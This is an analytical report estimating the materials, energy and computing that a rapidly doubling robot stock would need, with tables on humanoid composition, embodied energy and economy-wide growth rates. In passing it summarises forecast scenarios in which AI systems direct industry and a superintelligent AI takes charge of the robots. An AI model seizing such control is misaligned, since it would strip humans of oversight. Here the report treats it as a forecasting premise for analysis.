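# Energy and raw material demands of an exponentially growing robot stock

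## What do the scenarios say will double, and how is the demand counted?

Industrial robots weld car bodies and sort parcels, but people still make the robots and run the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply their production. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) expect this to change within years. They argue that once AI systems can steer machines through any manual job, robots could build more robots and the factories that make them. The number of robots would then double repeatedly until something ran short. The obvious candidates are electricity, steel, copper, aluminium and ore.

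The robot stock is the number of robots at work at a given moment, and robot output is the number that factories make per year. The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Forecasters disagree about how long it is, and at least as much about whether it applies to the robots or to the whole industry that makes and runs them.

### The claimed numbers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, tells a month-by-month story of how AI systems might overtake human researchers during 2027 and then take over directing heavy industry. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered this specific path roughly the most likely one, but even at publication their median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) was somewhat later than the story's.

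In one of the story's two endings, the United States and China race each other, and in 2028 both open special economic zones, where governments waive the usual permits and an AI acts as central planner. Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into making further capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it relied only on its own production, and faster in practice because it can trade with the human economy around it. By late 2029 robots and factories crowd the zones, and new zones open around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the new zones too, along with large parts of the ocean. The story contains no robot count for 2029 or 2030.

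In the other ending, the leading AI company slows down to make its systems safer, but the robots come sooner. The company starts buying car plants in February 2028. American factories build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, and the projection for mid-2028 is a million. That million covers humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that many of the new "robots" would be stationary and closer to machine tools.

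Today's stock of humanoid robots is tiny by comparison. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025) puts worldwide installations that year at about 16,000. Omdia's estimate, reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), was about 13,000, while IDC (2026) put shipments above 18,000. Shipments are growing quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and projects over 50,000 for the full year.

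A million a month is 12 million a year, or 240 times that projection. To reach that rate by the end of 2028, output would have to double about eight times, roughly once every four months. IDC forecasts 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. The comparison is a little unfair because the scenario's million includes vehicles and assembly machines, which industry already makes in large numbers.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, this jump comes from human workers converting existing factories while AI systems tell each of them what to install where. Robots making robots could not produce it. The conversion runs about five times faster than the American one in the Second World War. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he is sceptical of this part. He cites as a precedent Willow Run, the Ford plant that was finishing a bomber an hour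 three years after the government first asked for it. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examines the same ramp-up by looking at factories and component suppliers.

After the conversion, growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the organisation Forethought, estimates this in two ways, assuming today's machinery and plentiful AI to direct it. The first starts from US manufacturers, which in 2022 produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment they used. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the sector would double its capital in about two years. This calculation ignores wages, but Davidson and Hadshar assume that working around the clock would offset them. They also assume that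 better management by AI would speed up production a further two to four times, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

Their other estimate starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does the work of six American labourers who each earn $40,000 a year. Such a robot would earn back its price in five months. But that price includes only a fraction of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years, while a robot stock that doubles every year needs the whole new factory now. Correcting for this and for the expense of building quickly gives a doubling time of one or two years, which cheaper mental labour reduces to about one. They trust this estimate less than the one based on manufacturers. They are also slightly inconsistent, putting the first doublings at on the order of a year in the main text but at "a few years" at the end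 of the appendix. They note that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, sets out a slower scenario than *AI 2027*, which romeo had also worked on. The date changes much more than the pace. In early 2032 China has 200 million robots and makes 100 million a year, and the United States has 40 million. The text puts China's industrial robots at just over 2 million in 2024, so reaching 200 million means a hundredfold rise in less than eight years, or a doubling time of a little over a year. In one branch China has nearly a billion robots by late 2035, when a superintelligent AI takes charge of them and cuts the doubling time to a month. romeo wrote the scenario in three days and says that the robot storyline rests mostly on intuition.

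The doubling times in these scenarios refer to different things. The one-year figure in *AI 2027* is for the economy of the zones, including factories. Davidson and Hadshar define the doubling time by the number of robots and other machines that do physical work, but one of their calculations covers the buildings and equipment of a single sector, manufacturing, and the other covers only humanoids. The manufacturing calculation also assumes that the mines, power stations and railways that serve manufacturers will expand just as fast, without counting what that expansion requires.

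The scenarios agree that raw materials will not stop the process, though they discuss this only briefly. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect human-run mines to supply the early robots. By the time demand outgrows those mines, they expect superintelligent AIs to have found new deposits and new ways to work them. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used less, found substitutes or mined better. They call this a guess and ask for more research. But miners and engineers had decades to respond in an economy that has lately doubled about every twenty years, and would have only one year with a one-year doubling time.

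### The arithmetic of doubling

A starting stock S₀ grows to S₀ × 2ⁿ after n doublings, where n is the elapsed time divided by the doubling time. Three doublings multiply the stock by 8, five by 32, and ten by 1,024. Each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together, plus the original stock. For example, growth from 8 to 16 adds 8, one more than the 7 added by growth from 1 to 8.

The number of robots built each year depends on the stock and its doubling time. A stock S that doubles every T years grows by S × (2^(1/T) − 1) over the next year. That growth is 41 per cent of the starting stock if the doubling time is two years, 100 per cent if it is one year, and 300 per cent if it is six months. Replacements for worn-out robots add to the number built.

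*AI 2027* gives a figure for robot output but not for the robot stock, so this example assumes 12 million robots at the end of 2028 and a constant doubling time of one year. Factories then have to build 12 million robots during 2029, an average of one million a month, which fits the scenario's pace. The example also assumes that each robot draws an average of 100 watts over the year. This is only a placeholder, because Davidson and Hadshar use that figure, the power of a human body, for the efficient robots of a distant future.

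| End of year | Doublings | Robot stock (millions) | Built during the year (millions) | Running power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 12 | – | 1.2 |
| 2029 | 1 | 24 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 2030 | 2 | 48 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 2031 | 3 | 96 | 48 | 9.6 |
| 2032 | 4 | 192 | 96 | 19.2 |
| 2033 | 5 | 384 | 192 | 38.4 |

An error in the doubling time has a larger effect than an error in the starting stock. If the true stock in 2028 were ten times smaller, the later stocks would be reached about three years and four months late. Over the same five years, a two-year doubling time gives growth of between five and six times instead of 32 times, and a six-month doubling time gives about a thousand times.

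Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink. Production costs tend to fall as manufacturers make more of a product, and from studies of other industries they infer that the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If it took three, the middle of their range, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months and the three after that nine months. All nine would take five and a quarter years instead of nine. They caution that some other kind of equipment, whose costs fall more slowly, could limit growth. A constant one-year doubling time is therefore a milder claim than theirs and easier to test.

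### Power, energy and metal

Gigawatts (billions of watts) measure power, the rate of energy use. Watt-hours measure energy, which is power multiplied by time. A robot that draws 100 watts on average uses 876 kilowatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year. The 384 million robots in the bottom row of the table draw 38.4 gigawatts and use about 336 terawatt-hours (trillions of watt-hours) in a year. Power stations have to deliver the 38.4 gigawatts at any moment, and the yearly energy use determines how much fuel or sunlight they need.

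Running power is the electricity a robot draws while it works, averaged over the year. Embodied energy is the energy used to make it, from raw material to finished product, and much of that is coal and gas burned in furnaces. Which of the two matters more depends on how fast the stock grows. Suppose, for illustration, that making a robot takes as much energy as running it for a year. At a steady growth rate, the number of robots made each year is the stock times 0.69 divided by the doubling time in years. If the stock doubles every twenty years, making new robots adds about 3.5 per cent to the energy that the existing ones use. If it doubles every year, it adds about 70 per cent. In a slowly growing economy, the energy for making a machine often looks small beside the energy for running it, but this does not hold when the stock doubles so quickly.

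Metal works in a similar way. The copper inside working robots is a stock, in tonnes, while the copper that leaves a smelter is a flow, in tonnes per year. With a one-year doubling time, the year's flow into new robots has to equal all the copper that the robots contained on 1 January, and the flow has to double again the year after. A smelter that just meets this year's demand will meet only half of next year's, so smelting capacity has to double too, which means building more smelters.

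### Three accounts of demand

Demand can sensibly be counted in three ways, depending on how far that chain is followed. The narrow account covers only the robots' metal, embodied energy and running power. The middle account adds the computers that control the robots and the factories that make them. In *AI 2027*, the robots are most capable when large AIs in distant data centres control them, and they fall back on smaller on-board AIs when the connection fails, so data centres use part of the electricity behind each robot's work. The wide account covers the whole robot economy, meaning the robots and the mines, mills, factories, power plants and data centres that make and run them.

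On the narrow account, the scenario's first number, a million robots a month, requires a modest amount of material. Even if each robot weighed as much as a two-ton car, far more than a humanoid weighs, the total would be 24 million tons a year. American car makers already build about a million cars a month, so their suppliers deliver roughly that much. The middle account adds factories and computers. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. If robot factories are similar, including them less than doubles the weight of material. The computers' share is harder to estimate because it depends on how much of the robots' computing happens in data centres.

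Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude from the Shanghai figures that a fully robotic economy could perhaps reproduce itself in less than a year. But the comparison leaves out the steel, aluminium, battery materials and electricity that the plant buys from other plants. The wide account includes these inputs, and the demand it counts becomes enormous once the robot economy is large. In the scenario, the robot economy eventually equals the human economy in size and has to procure its own materials and energy. Doubling again at that point means building, in about a year, as much mining, smelting and generating capacity as an economy of that size has in total.

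Which account fits best depends on the date. Davidson and Hadshar point out that growth could continue for a while by diverting a rising share of existing factories to robots. The narrow and middle accounts are close to the truth for those early doublings, because existing mines and power stations can supply them. The wide account becomes more accurate as the spare and divertible capacity runs out. However, it will overstate what must be built if it simply scales up today's economy, because a robot economy needs no schools, restaurants or housing.

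## What does one robot take to build and to run?

Every account of demand starts from the materials, embodied energy and running power of a single robot. A broader account also includes the electricity that its computers use. A humanoid is a convenient unit because commodity analysts have begun to estimate what materials it contains.

Makers usually publish a robot's weight, battery capacity and number of joints, but seldom what it is made of. Breakdowns by material come mostly from consultancies whose clients, miners and metal traders, would profit from growing demand. The most detailed copper estimate is in S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), which Google and several mining companies, including BHP and Rio Tinto, supported. S&P Global says it is solely responsible for the content.

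### What a humanoid consists of

A robot's weight is the best-known number. A product list by the investment firm Tribeca gives 57 kilograms for Optimus Gen 2, the humanoid Tesla showed in 2023, and 65 kilograms for Digit, Agility Robotics' warehouse robot. Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* puts the average at around 60 kilograms. Frank Nikolic, writing for the commodities consultancy CRU, gives 50 to 90 kilograms for current models and notes that lighter ones are starting to appear.

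Much of that weight is in the joints. According to *The Humanoid Graveyard*, from the trade site Humanoid.guide, a humanoid has 20 to 40 electric motors, each paired with a reducer, a gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. The skeleton has 30 to 50 structural parts made of aluminium alloy, carbon fibre or titanium, and 1,000 to 3,000 specialised fasteners and similar parts hold it together.

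Nikolic gives the fullest list of metals: 17 to 25 kilograms of aluminium, 4 to 8 of copper, 4 to 8 of battery metals (lithium, nickel and cobalt) and 1 to 2 of rare-earth elements. He gives no numbers for the steel, plastics and other materials that make up the rest. His list therefore omits about half of the robot's mass, including nearly all of its steel. The missing mass is 24 kilograms for a 50-kilogram robot, using his low figures, and 47 kilograms for a 90-kilogram robot, using his high figures.

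S&P Global also estimates 4 to 8 kilograms of copper per robot: 2 to 3.5 in motors and actuators (the units that move the joints), 1 to 2 in wiring and connectors, 0.5 to 1.5 in the battery, and 0.5 to 1 in sensors and chips. The identical ranges may well have a common origin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. S&P Global uses 8 kilograms for its projections, while Nikolic's totals work out to 6. Adamas Intelligence provides a rough check, saying that ten billion humanoids would take four times the world's yearly copper output. With output at about 23 million tonnes, that is roughly 9 kilograms each.

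The same check gives a different result for the battery. Adamas Intelligence estimates that those ten billion robots would need 14 times the yearly supply of lithium, 8 times that of cobalt and 4 times that of nickel. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) lists yearly production of about 240,000 tonnes of lithium, 290,000 of cobalt and 3.7 million of nickel. Together these figures imply about 2 kilograms of the three metals per robot, three-quarters of it nickel, which is half of Nikolic's lower figure. The number of batteries may explain the gap. Optimus carries a pack of 2.3 kilowatt-hours, and Adamas Intelligence expects commercial owners to keep several packs per robot so that it can work around the clock. Two to four packs would account for Nikolic's range. If makers chose lithium iron phosphate batteries, the packs would contain no nickel or cobalt.

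The table compares the published figures with a 60-kilogram reference robot, which the energy calculations below use. The robot has one battery pack, assumed to store about 200 watt-hours per kilogram. The values for steel, plastics and electronics are guesses that make up the remaining weight. The 12 kilograms of steel would cover gears, bearings, shafts, screws and the iron cores of the motors, at a few hundred grams per joint.

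| Part | Published range (kg) | Reference robot (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 17–25 | 20 |
| Copper outside the battery | 3.5–6.5 | 5 |
| Battery pack | – | 12 |
| Rare-earth magnets | 3.5–4 | 3.5 |
| Steel | – | 12 |
| Plastics and composites | – | 5.5 |
| Electronics | – | 2 |
| Whole robot | 50–90 | 60 |

More capable robots could need more of everything that goes into a joint. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts 28 joint actuators in the body of Optimus and another 50 in its newest hands. Denain and Rivière assume a simpler robot without dexterous hands, but think that adding them could multiply the number of reducers by three or more. Finger motors are small, however, so the total weight of the motors would grow much less than their number.

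### Comparison with a car and an industrial arm

Benjamin Todd writes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that a car weighs 1,500 kilograms, a humanoid robot weighs 80, and the robot uses about 10 per cent of a car's materials. By weight, the share is about 5 per cent. The two percentages agree if a converted car industry would turn only half of its former tonnage into robots, as he assumes elsewhere in the essay.

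A humanoid robot contains a larger share of aluminium, copper and rare-earth magnets than a car does. A car is mostly steel and perhaps a tenth aluminium, while the reference robot is a third aluminium. A conventional car contains roughly 25 kilograms of copper, less than 2 per cent of its weight. S&P Global estimates that an electric car needs 2.9 times as much, which would bring the share to between 4 and 5 per cent. A 60-kilogram humanoid with 4 to 8 kilograms of copper is 7 to 13 per cent copper. An electric car typically has one or two kilograms of rare-earth magnets in its drive motor, about a thousandth of its weight, and the humanoid contains a greater weight of magnets than that.

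Industrial arms contain the same materials in different proportions. *Materials of Individual Parts of the Robot*, a page from one maker's manual, lists cast iron for the base and main frames, copper for motors and wiring, and aluminium only for smaller parts such as the wrist cover. The motors and brakes contain neodymium or samarium-cobalt magnets. The list for ABB's small IRB 1200 arm, in the *Decommissioning* chapter of its manual, is nearly the same. Neither list gives weights, so the materials can't be compared kilogram by kilogram. An arm bolted to the floor can have a heavy base, which helps keep it steady. A humanoid has to carry its own frame, battery and motors on two legs, so designers choose light metal and the strongest magnets they can get.

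That choice also raises the cost. McKinsey estimates that the parts of a humanoid currently cost between $30,000 and $150,000, and that actuators account for 40 to 60 per cent of this. Structural parts, which contain most of the aluminium, and batteries each account for 5 to 10 per cent.

### Magnets

Humanoid robots contain an unusually high proportion of rare-earth magnets. The price-reporting agency Argus Media cites industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kilograms per robot, and Humanoid.guide gives the same figure. That is about 6 per cent of the robot's weight, some fifty times the share in an electric car. Adamas Intelligence counts 36 motors in an average humanoid, which works out to about 100 grams of magnets per motor.

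The usual magnet is neodymium-iron-boron, and commercial versions are about 30 per cent rare earth by weight. A robot with 3.5 to 4 kilograms of magnets therefore contains a little over one kilogram of rare-earth elements, near the bottom of Nikolic's range of 1 to 2 kilograms. The top of his range would require nearly 7 kilograms of magnets, more than a tenth of the weight of a 60-kilogram robot, which seems too high for today's designs.

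Some of that rare earth has to be dysprosium, which lets a magnet keep its strength when the motor gets hot. Binder puts it at 2 to 4 per cent of the magnet's mass, or between 70 and 160 grams per robot if all its magnets are heat-resistant. Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar.

Through 2025 and 2026, control of the supply was the more pressing problem. According to McKinsey, China has about 69 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of the capacity for processing magnets. A country that wanted to make humanoids without Chinese magnets could therefore find some ore elsewhere but little capacity to process it. Further along the chain, 63 per cent of the key companies that supply humanoid components are under Chinese control, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

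In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. In October it announced much broader controls, then suspended those for a year in November after agreeing to a truce with the United States. The licences directly affected robot production. McKinsey notes that Elon Musk publicly said the supply of magnets had affected production of Optimus.

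Prices also rose in response. The consultant Chris Berry told S&P Global (2026) in February 2026 that neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the starting material for the magnets, had doubled in price since July 2025, from about $60,000 to more than $120,000. The article gives these prices per kilogram, but they must be per tonne. At $120 a kilogram, the oxide for one robot costs about $150, or 0.5% of the parts cost of the cheapest humanoid in McKinsey's range. Even a tenfold price increase would not stop anyone from building robots that do useful work, but a refused licence would stop at least those makers with no other supplier.

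Manufacturers have a few ways to respond, none of them quick. In the United States, MP Materials is expanding its rare-earth operations at Mountain Pass in California, and Vulcan Elements has built a magnet factory in North Carolina. Japanese companies such as Proterial and Aichi Steel are developing magnets without rare earths. Berry told S&P Global that he expects Tesla and its Chinese competitors to be either stockpiling magnets or investing in supply chains that need fewer rare earths.

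The remaining option is to change the motor. Binder writes that ferrite magnets, a cheap ceramic type, have about a tenth of the energy product of neodymium magnets. Energy product measures a magnet's strength for its volume, so a ferrite motor has to be much bigger and heavier to produce the same torque. A factory arm could tolerate the extra size and weight more easily than a walking robot. Adamas Intelligence points to motors that use coils instead of permanent magnets, which would need more copper.

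### The energy to build one

Full life-cycle assessments of humanoids are hard to find, so the simplest way to estimate the embodied energy is to multiply the mass of each material by the energy needed to make a kilogram of it. The energy values below are round numbers within the ranges that engineering handbooks usually give for material made from ore. The values for aluminium, steel and copper could be off by a third, and those for magnets and electronics by a factor of two or more. The electronics value assumes that two kilograms of electronics take about as much energy to make as a laptop. All values are in megajoules of fuel energy, and 3.6 megajoules equal one kilowatt-hour.

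| Part | Mass (kg) | Energy per kg (MJ) | Energy (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Electronics | 2 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Battery pack | 12 | 200 | 2,400 |
| Rare-earth magnets | 3.5 | 300 | 1,050 |
| Plastics and composites | 5.5 | 100 | 550 |
| Steel | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| Copper outside the battery | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Sum | 60 | | 11,660 |

The materials and components take almost 12 gigajoules (12,000 megajoules) to produce. Machining, heat treatment and assembly take more energy, as does producing the metal that is cut away as swarf, because a milled part often starts as a much heavier block. Allowing about 5 gigajoules for these gives a total of 17 gigajoules, or 4.7 megawatt-hours. The inputs are uncertain, so anything from 10 to 30 gigajoules is plausible. This total excludes the energy that went into the factory, which is counted in the middle and wide accounts.

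Aluminium is the largest entry and the easiest to check. Binder gives about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity for smelting a tonne, so the 20 kilograms in the reference robot take 300 kilowatt-hours. A power station that turns 40 per cent of its fuel into electricity would burn 135 megajoules of fuel per kilogram of aluminium for smelting alone. Refining the ore and making the carbon electrodes account for most of the remaining 65 megajoules per kilogram.

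Recycled aluminium needs only about a tenth as much energy, which would lower the robot's total by more than 3 gigajoules. This saving is hard to achieve even for cars, according to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), because scrapyards struggle to separate the different alloys and lose much of the material. A rapidly growing robot stock would also have few old robots to recycle. If robots last seven years and output doubles every year, factories build 128 robots for each one that wears out, so old robots would supply less than 1 per cent of the metal for new ones. Scrap from cars and buildings could help, but most of the aluminium would have to come from ore.

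### Running power

Dividing a robot's battery capacity by its working time gives one estimate of its average power draw. Adamas Intelligence says that the 2.3-kilowatt-hour pack in Optimus lasts for about eight hours of work of mixed intensity. That is an average of 0.29 kilowatts, close to the 0.3 that Todd uses. Charging and discharging the battery wastes perhaps a tenth of the energy, so the grid has to supply slightly more. During intensive activity Optimus uses around 0.5 kilowatts, which would empty the pack in less than five hours.

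Binder assumes about 1 kilowatt in his model of a fully automated economy. He does not derive the number, and has little reason to, because electricity for the robots' bodies is a small cost in his calculation either way. One kilowatt is twice what Optimus draws during intensive work, so it looks like a cautious allowance for heavier jobs and larger machines. Running continuously for a year, a robot uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours at 0.3 kilowatts and 8,760 at 1 kilowatt. The doubling table's 100-watt placeholder for running power should therefore be three to ten times higher for anything like today's machines.

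How much work a robot does for this electricity depends on its speed. Binder assumes that a robot produces as much per hour as a person. In his model one robot body replaces about four workers, because it can work nearly all 8,760 hours of the year and an employee works about 2,000. According to MERICS, the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese humanoid maker, says that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". At that speed a robot would replace about two workers and use twice as much energy per unit of work.

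### The computers that control it

Today, much of the computing needed to process camera images and decide on each movement happens on board. MERICS reports that UBTech, Unitree, AgiBot and other Chinese makers were among the first to receive Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots that draws between 40 and 130 watts by Nvidia's specification. The battery powers this module, so the 0.3 kilowatts calculated above already include an on-board computer. However, such modules may not be powerful enough for general manual work, because most of the impressive demonstrations by today's humanoids involve pre-programmed movements or a remote human operator.

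Binder instead puts all the computing in data centres. He bases the amount needed on the human brain. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 1 petaFLOP per second (a million billion arithmetic operations each second) is plausibly enough to match the brain's performance. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips delivers about 30 times that and, by Binder's figures, uses about 12 kilowatts of data-centre electricity. An employee works only 2,000 hours a year, so replacing one takes an average of 0.23 petaFLOPs per second over the year. One server can therefore provide enough computing to replace 130 workers, at about 92 watts per worker. A robot that replaces four workers needs 0.37 kilowatts for computing.

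In Binder's central case, a robot's computing uses as much electricity as the body of an Optimus, or about a third as much as the body in his own model. He estimates that a server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. That makes computing about $13,000 per robot, compared with $30,000 for the body.

The estimate of the brain's processing power is the weak point, because Carlsmith's plausible range runs from a hundredth of his central figure to a hundred times it. One robot's computing could therefore draw anywhere from 4 watts, which is negligible, to 40 kilowatts, which is far more than the body uses. Matching the brain's raw processing would also not guarantee an equally capable program. Early software may waste most of the computing it gets, and specialised software may need much less than a brain does for the same task. Binder mentions that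 specialised software may need less, and also tests the effect of a tenfold higher requirement, which would be 3.7 kilowatts per robot.

Todd estimates a robot's computing needs from prices and gets a high number. He assumes that a person takes in or produces about 300 tokens (fragments of words) per minute, and that video and cross-checking multiply this by ten. A robot would then need 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost about $10 with o1, OpenAI's most expensive model when he wrote. Binder puts the rent of an H100 chip at $2.50 an hour, so $10 would rent four, or half a server, drawing about 6 kilowatts. The true figure must have been lower, since OpenAI's price also covered staff, other costs and profit. Todd expects the cost to become negligible within six years because algorithms improve about threefold every year.

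Both approaches therefore suggest that the first robots capable of general work might need several kilowatts each for computing, and later ones much less. Improvements in chips also suggest that power needs will fall, since chips released after the H100, which dates from 2022, do more calculations per watt.

Computing needs copper as well as electricity. Home, in *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, cites S&P Global's figures of 47 tonnes per megawatt for an AI training data centre in China and 39 for AI data centres elsewhere. A tonne per megawatt equals a kilogram per kilowatt, so 0.37 kilowatts of computing would require 14 to 17 kilograms. That is two or three times the copper in the robot itself, without counting the power lines and generators that supply the data centre. The estimate is at least as uncertain as Carlsmith's, but it shows that leaving out the computers,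 as the narrow account does, can omit most of the copper.

### What dominates over a robot's life

Few humanoids have worked for long, so their lifespan is not well established. Nikolic assumes five to ten years, averaging seven. Todd assumes three years of continuous work. *Renaissance of hardware*, from the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, warns that actuators, gears and batteries for humanoids only partly meet industrial requirements for service life, which favours the shorter figure for now.

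The table converts the electricity for running a robot into the fuel a power station would burn to generate it, so that it can be compared with the energy for building the robot. At 40 per cent efficiency, each kilowatt-hour takes 9 megajoules of fuel.

| Item | Per year (GJ of fuel) | Over 3 years | Over 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the robot (once) | – | 17 | 17 |
| Running the body at 0.3 kW | 24 | 71 | 166 |
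| Running the body at 1 kW | 79 | 237 | 552 |
| Computing at 0.37 kW | 29 | 88 | 204 |

Running a robot takes far more energy than building it. If the body draws 0.3 kilowatts and computing draws Binder's central figure, the two use similar amounts and the robot needs about 0.7 kilowatts in total. Building then accounts for about 10 per cent of total energy use over three years and 4 per cent over seven. With Binder's figure of 1 kilowatt for the body, the robot needs about 1.4 kilowatts. If the power came from solar panels or reactors, which burn no fuel, it would make sense to count only the electricity itself. Running the body at 0.3 kilowatts for three years would then take 28 gigajoules, still more than the 17 gigajoules needed to build it.

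Spare parts somewhat raise manufacturing's share of a robot's total energy use. A robot that works around the clock and gets eight hours from a charge goes through about 1,100 full charges a year. Lithium-ion packs typically last 1,000 to 3,000 charges, so the robot would wear one out every one to three years. At 2.4 gigajoules per pack, making replacement batteries for seven years could take as much energy as making the whole robot. Owners could avoid this by running the robot from a cable where the work allows it, an option Adamas Intelligence raises for repetitive tasks in clear spaces. Todd assumes that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price every year. If the energy used to make the parts is proportional to that cost, three years of repairs would take as much energy as making the robot.

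Rapid growth of the stock also raises manufacturing's share of energy use. If the stock doubles every year, building new robots takes 12 gigajoules a year for each robot already working. Each working robot's body and computing use 53 to 108 gigajoules a year. Manufacturing therefore adds 11 to 22 per cent to this energy use, compared with 70 per cent in the earlier illustration. If the computing were negligible and the body drew 0.3 kilowatts, manufacturing would add about 50 per cent.

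## What must a robot economy build besides robots?

To be useful, a factory robot needs a machine to load, steel to put in it, a power line and a roof. Once the existing factories are full, doubling the robot stock means doubling all of these as well, and they cost far more than the robots do.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the buildings and equipment of US businesses at about $27 trillion. Adding the roads, water systems and public power companies those businesses depend on brings the total to about $34 trillion, or some $225,000 for each of roughly 150 million workers. At Binder's prices, a robot and its computing cost about $43,000 and replace four workers, so the machines that take over one worker's job cost about $11,000. By this rough comparison, they add only 5 per cent to the capital the worker was already using.

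To double its output, a robot economy must also build the other 95 per cent again. How fast it can do this depends on how much steel, machinery and building work it takes to make more steel, machinery and buildings. Governments have collected data on this for decades.

### From purchase records to a growth rate

The data come in input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). The Census Bureau still surveys American businesses every five years. The tables take years to compile, so the latest detailed set describes 2017.

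Binder works with 398 industries. For each, the tables give the inputs that a dollar of output uses up, such as the ore, electricity and machine parts that go into a dollar of aluminium. Separate official accounts give the buildings and equipment that the industry must already own to produce that dollar. These accounts divide capital into about 60 types of asset, and Binder assigns each type to the industry that makes it. In these accounts, equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value each year through wear, and structures 2 to 4 per cent.

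He then sets household consumption and exports to zero. Everything an industry makes must now go into other industries' current production, into replacing worn-out capital or into new capital. If all industries grow at the same yearly rate g, the new capital they need each year is g times what they already have. This gives one equation for the whole economy:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's output. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital that must be in place. If g is too high, some industries would have to deliver more than they can make. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies to matrices with no negative entries, implies that only one value of g allows every industry a positive output with nothing left over. This is the maximum growth rate, also called the Von Neumann growth rate. The solution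 also gives the industries' relative sizes.

All of these rates compound continuously, so 0.69 divided by the rate gives the doubling time in years.

### A toy economy of steel and machines

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. It has two industries, and none of the output goes to consumers. A steelworks needs 0.8 tonnes of machines for every tonne of steel it makes per year. A machine shop needs 0.25 tonnes of machines for every tonne of machines it makes per year. It also uses 1.25 tonnes of steel per tonne of machines, because some of the steel ends up as scrap. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

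An example economy has 1,000 tonnes of machines, 800 in the steelworks and 200 in the machine shop. The steelworks makes 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly what the machine shop needs to make 800 tonnes of machines. Of these, 100 tonnes replace worn-out machines and 700 are new. The stock therefore grows at 0.70 a year and doubles in almost exactly one year. The growth rate is 1 / (0.8 × 1.25 + 0.25) − 0.1. The expression in brackets is the weight of machines needed, directly and through the steelworks, to produce one tonne of machines per year.

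Growth depends heavily on how the machines are divided between the two plants. If each plant had 500 tonnes of machines, the steelworks could make only 625 tonnes of steel. The machine shop could then make 500 tonnes of machines, using a quarter of its capacity, and after wear the stock would grow by only 400 tonnes. The owners would have to put nearly all new machines into the steelworks until the balance was right. The present US economy has a similar problem on a larger scale, and Binder estimates that the transition would take several years.

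Suppose we now include robots, with every 100 tonnes of other machines needing 5 tonnes of robots to run them. If robots take as much steel per tonne and wear out as fast as other machines, the bracket grows by 5 per cent and the growth rate falls from 0.70 to 0.66, so doubling takes two or three weeks longer. If the robots were ten times as heavy, the rate would be 0.43 and doubling would take 1.6 years. Heavier robots slow growth, but their mass has to rise a long way before it slows growth as much as the mass of the steelworks does.

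### Growth rates in the full calculation

The maximum growth rate depends on how many hours a week factories run, because a machine that runs twice as long makes twice as much. Binder uses the Census Bureau's survey of plant capacity to define four cases. In the first, plants run as they do today. In the second, they run at full capacity during their present shifts. In the third, they run as they would in an emergency such as wartime, with staff around the clock but normal stops for maintenance and cooling. In the fourth, they run without ever stopping.

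| Plants run | Free labour (rate per year) | With robots and computing | Robots and computing ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity in present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| As in an emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Without ever stopping | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

With free labour, the doubling time is 1.1 years if plants run today's hours and half a year if they never stop. Including the cost of robots and computing at Binder's central prices lengthens these only to 1.2 and 0.55 years. Even in the table's slowest case, with today's hours and both robots and computing ten times as costly, the doubling time is about two years.

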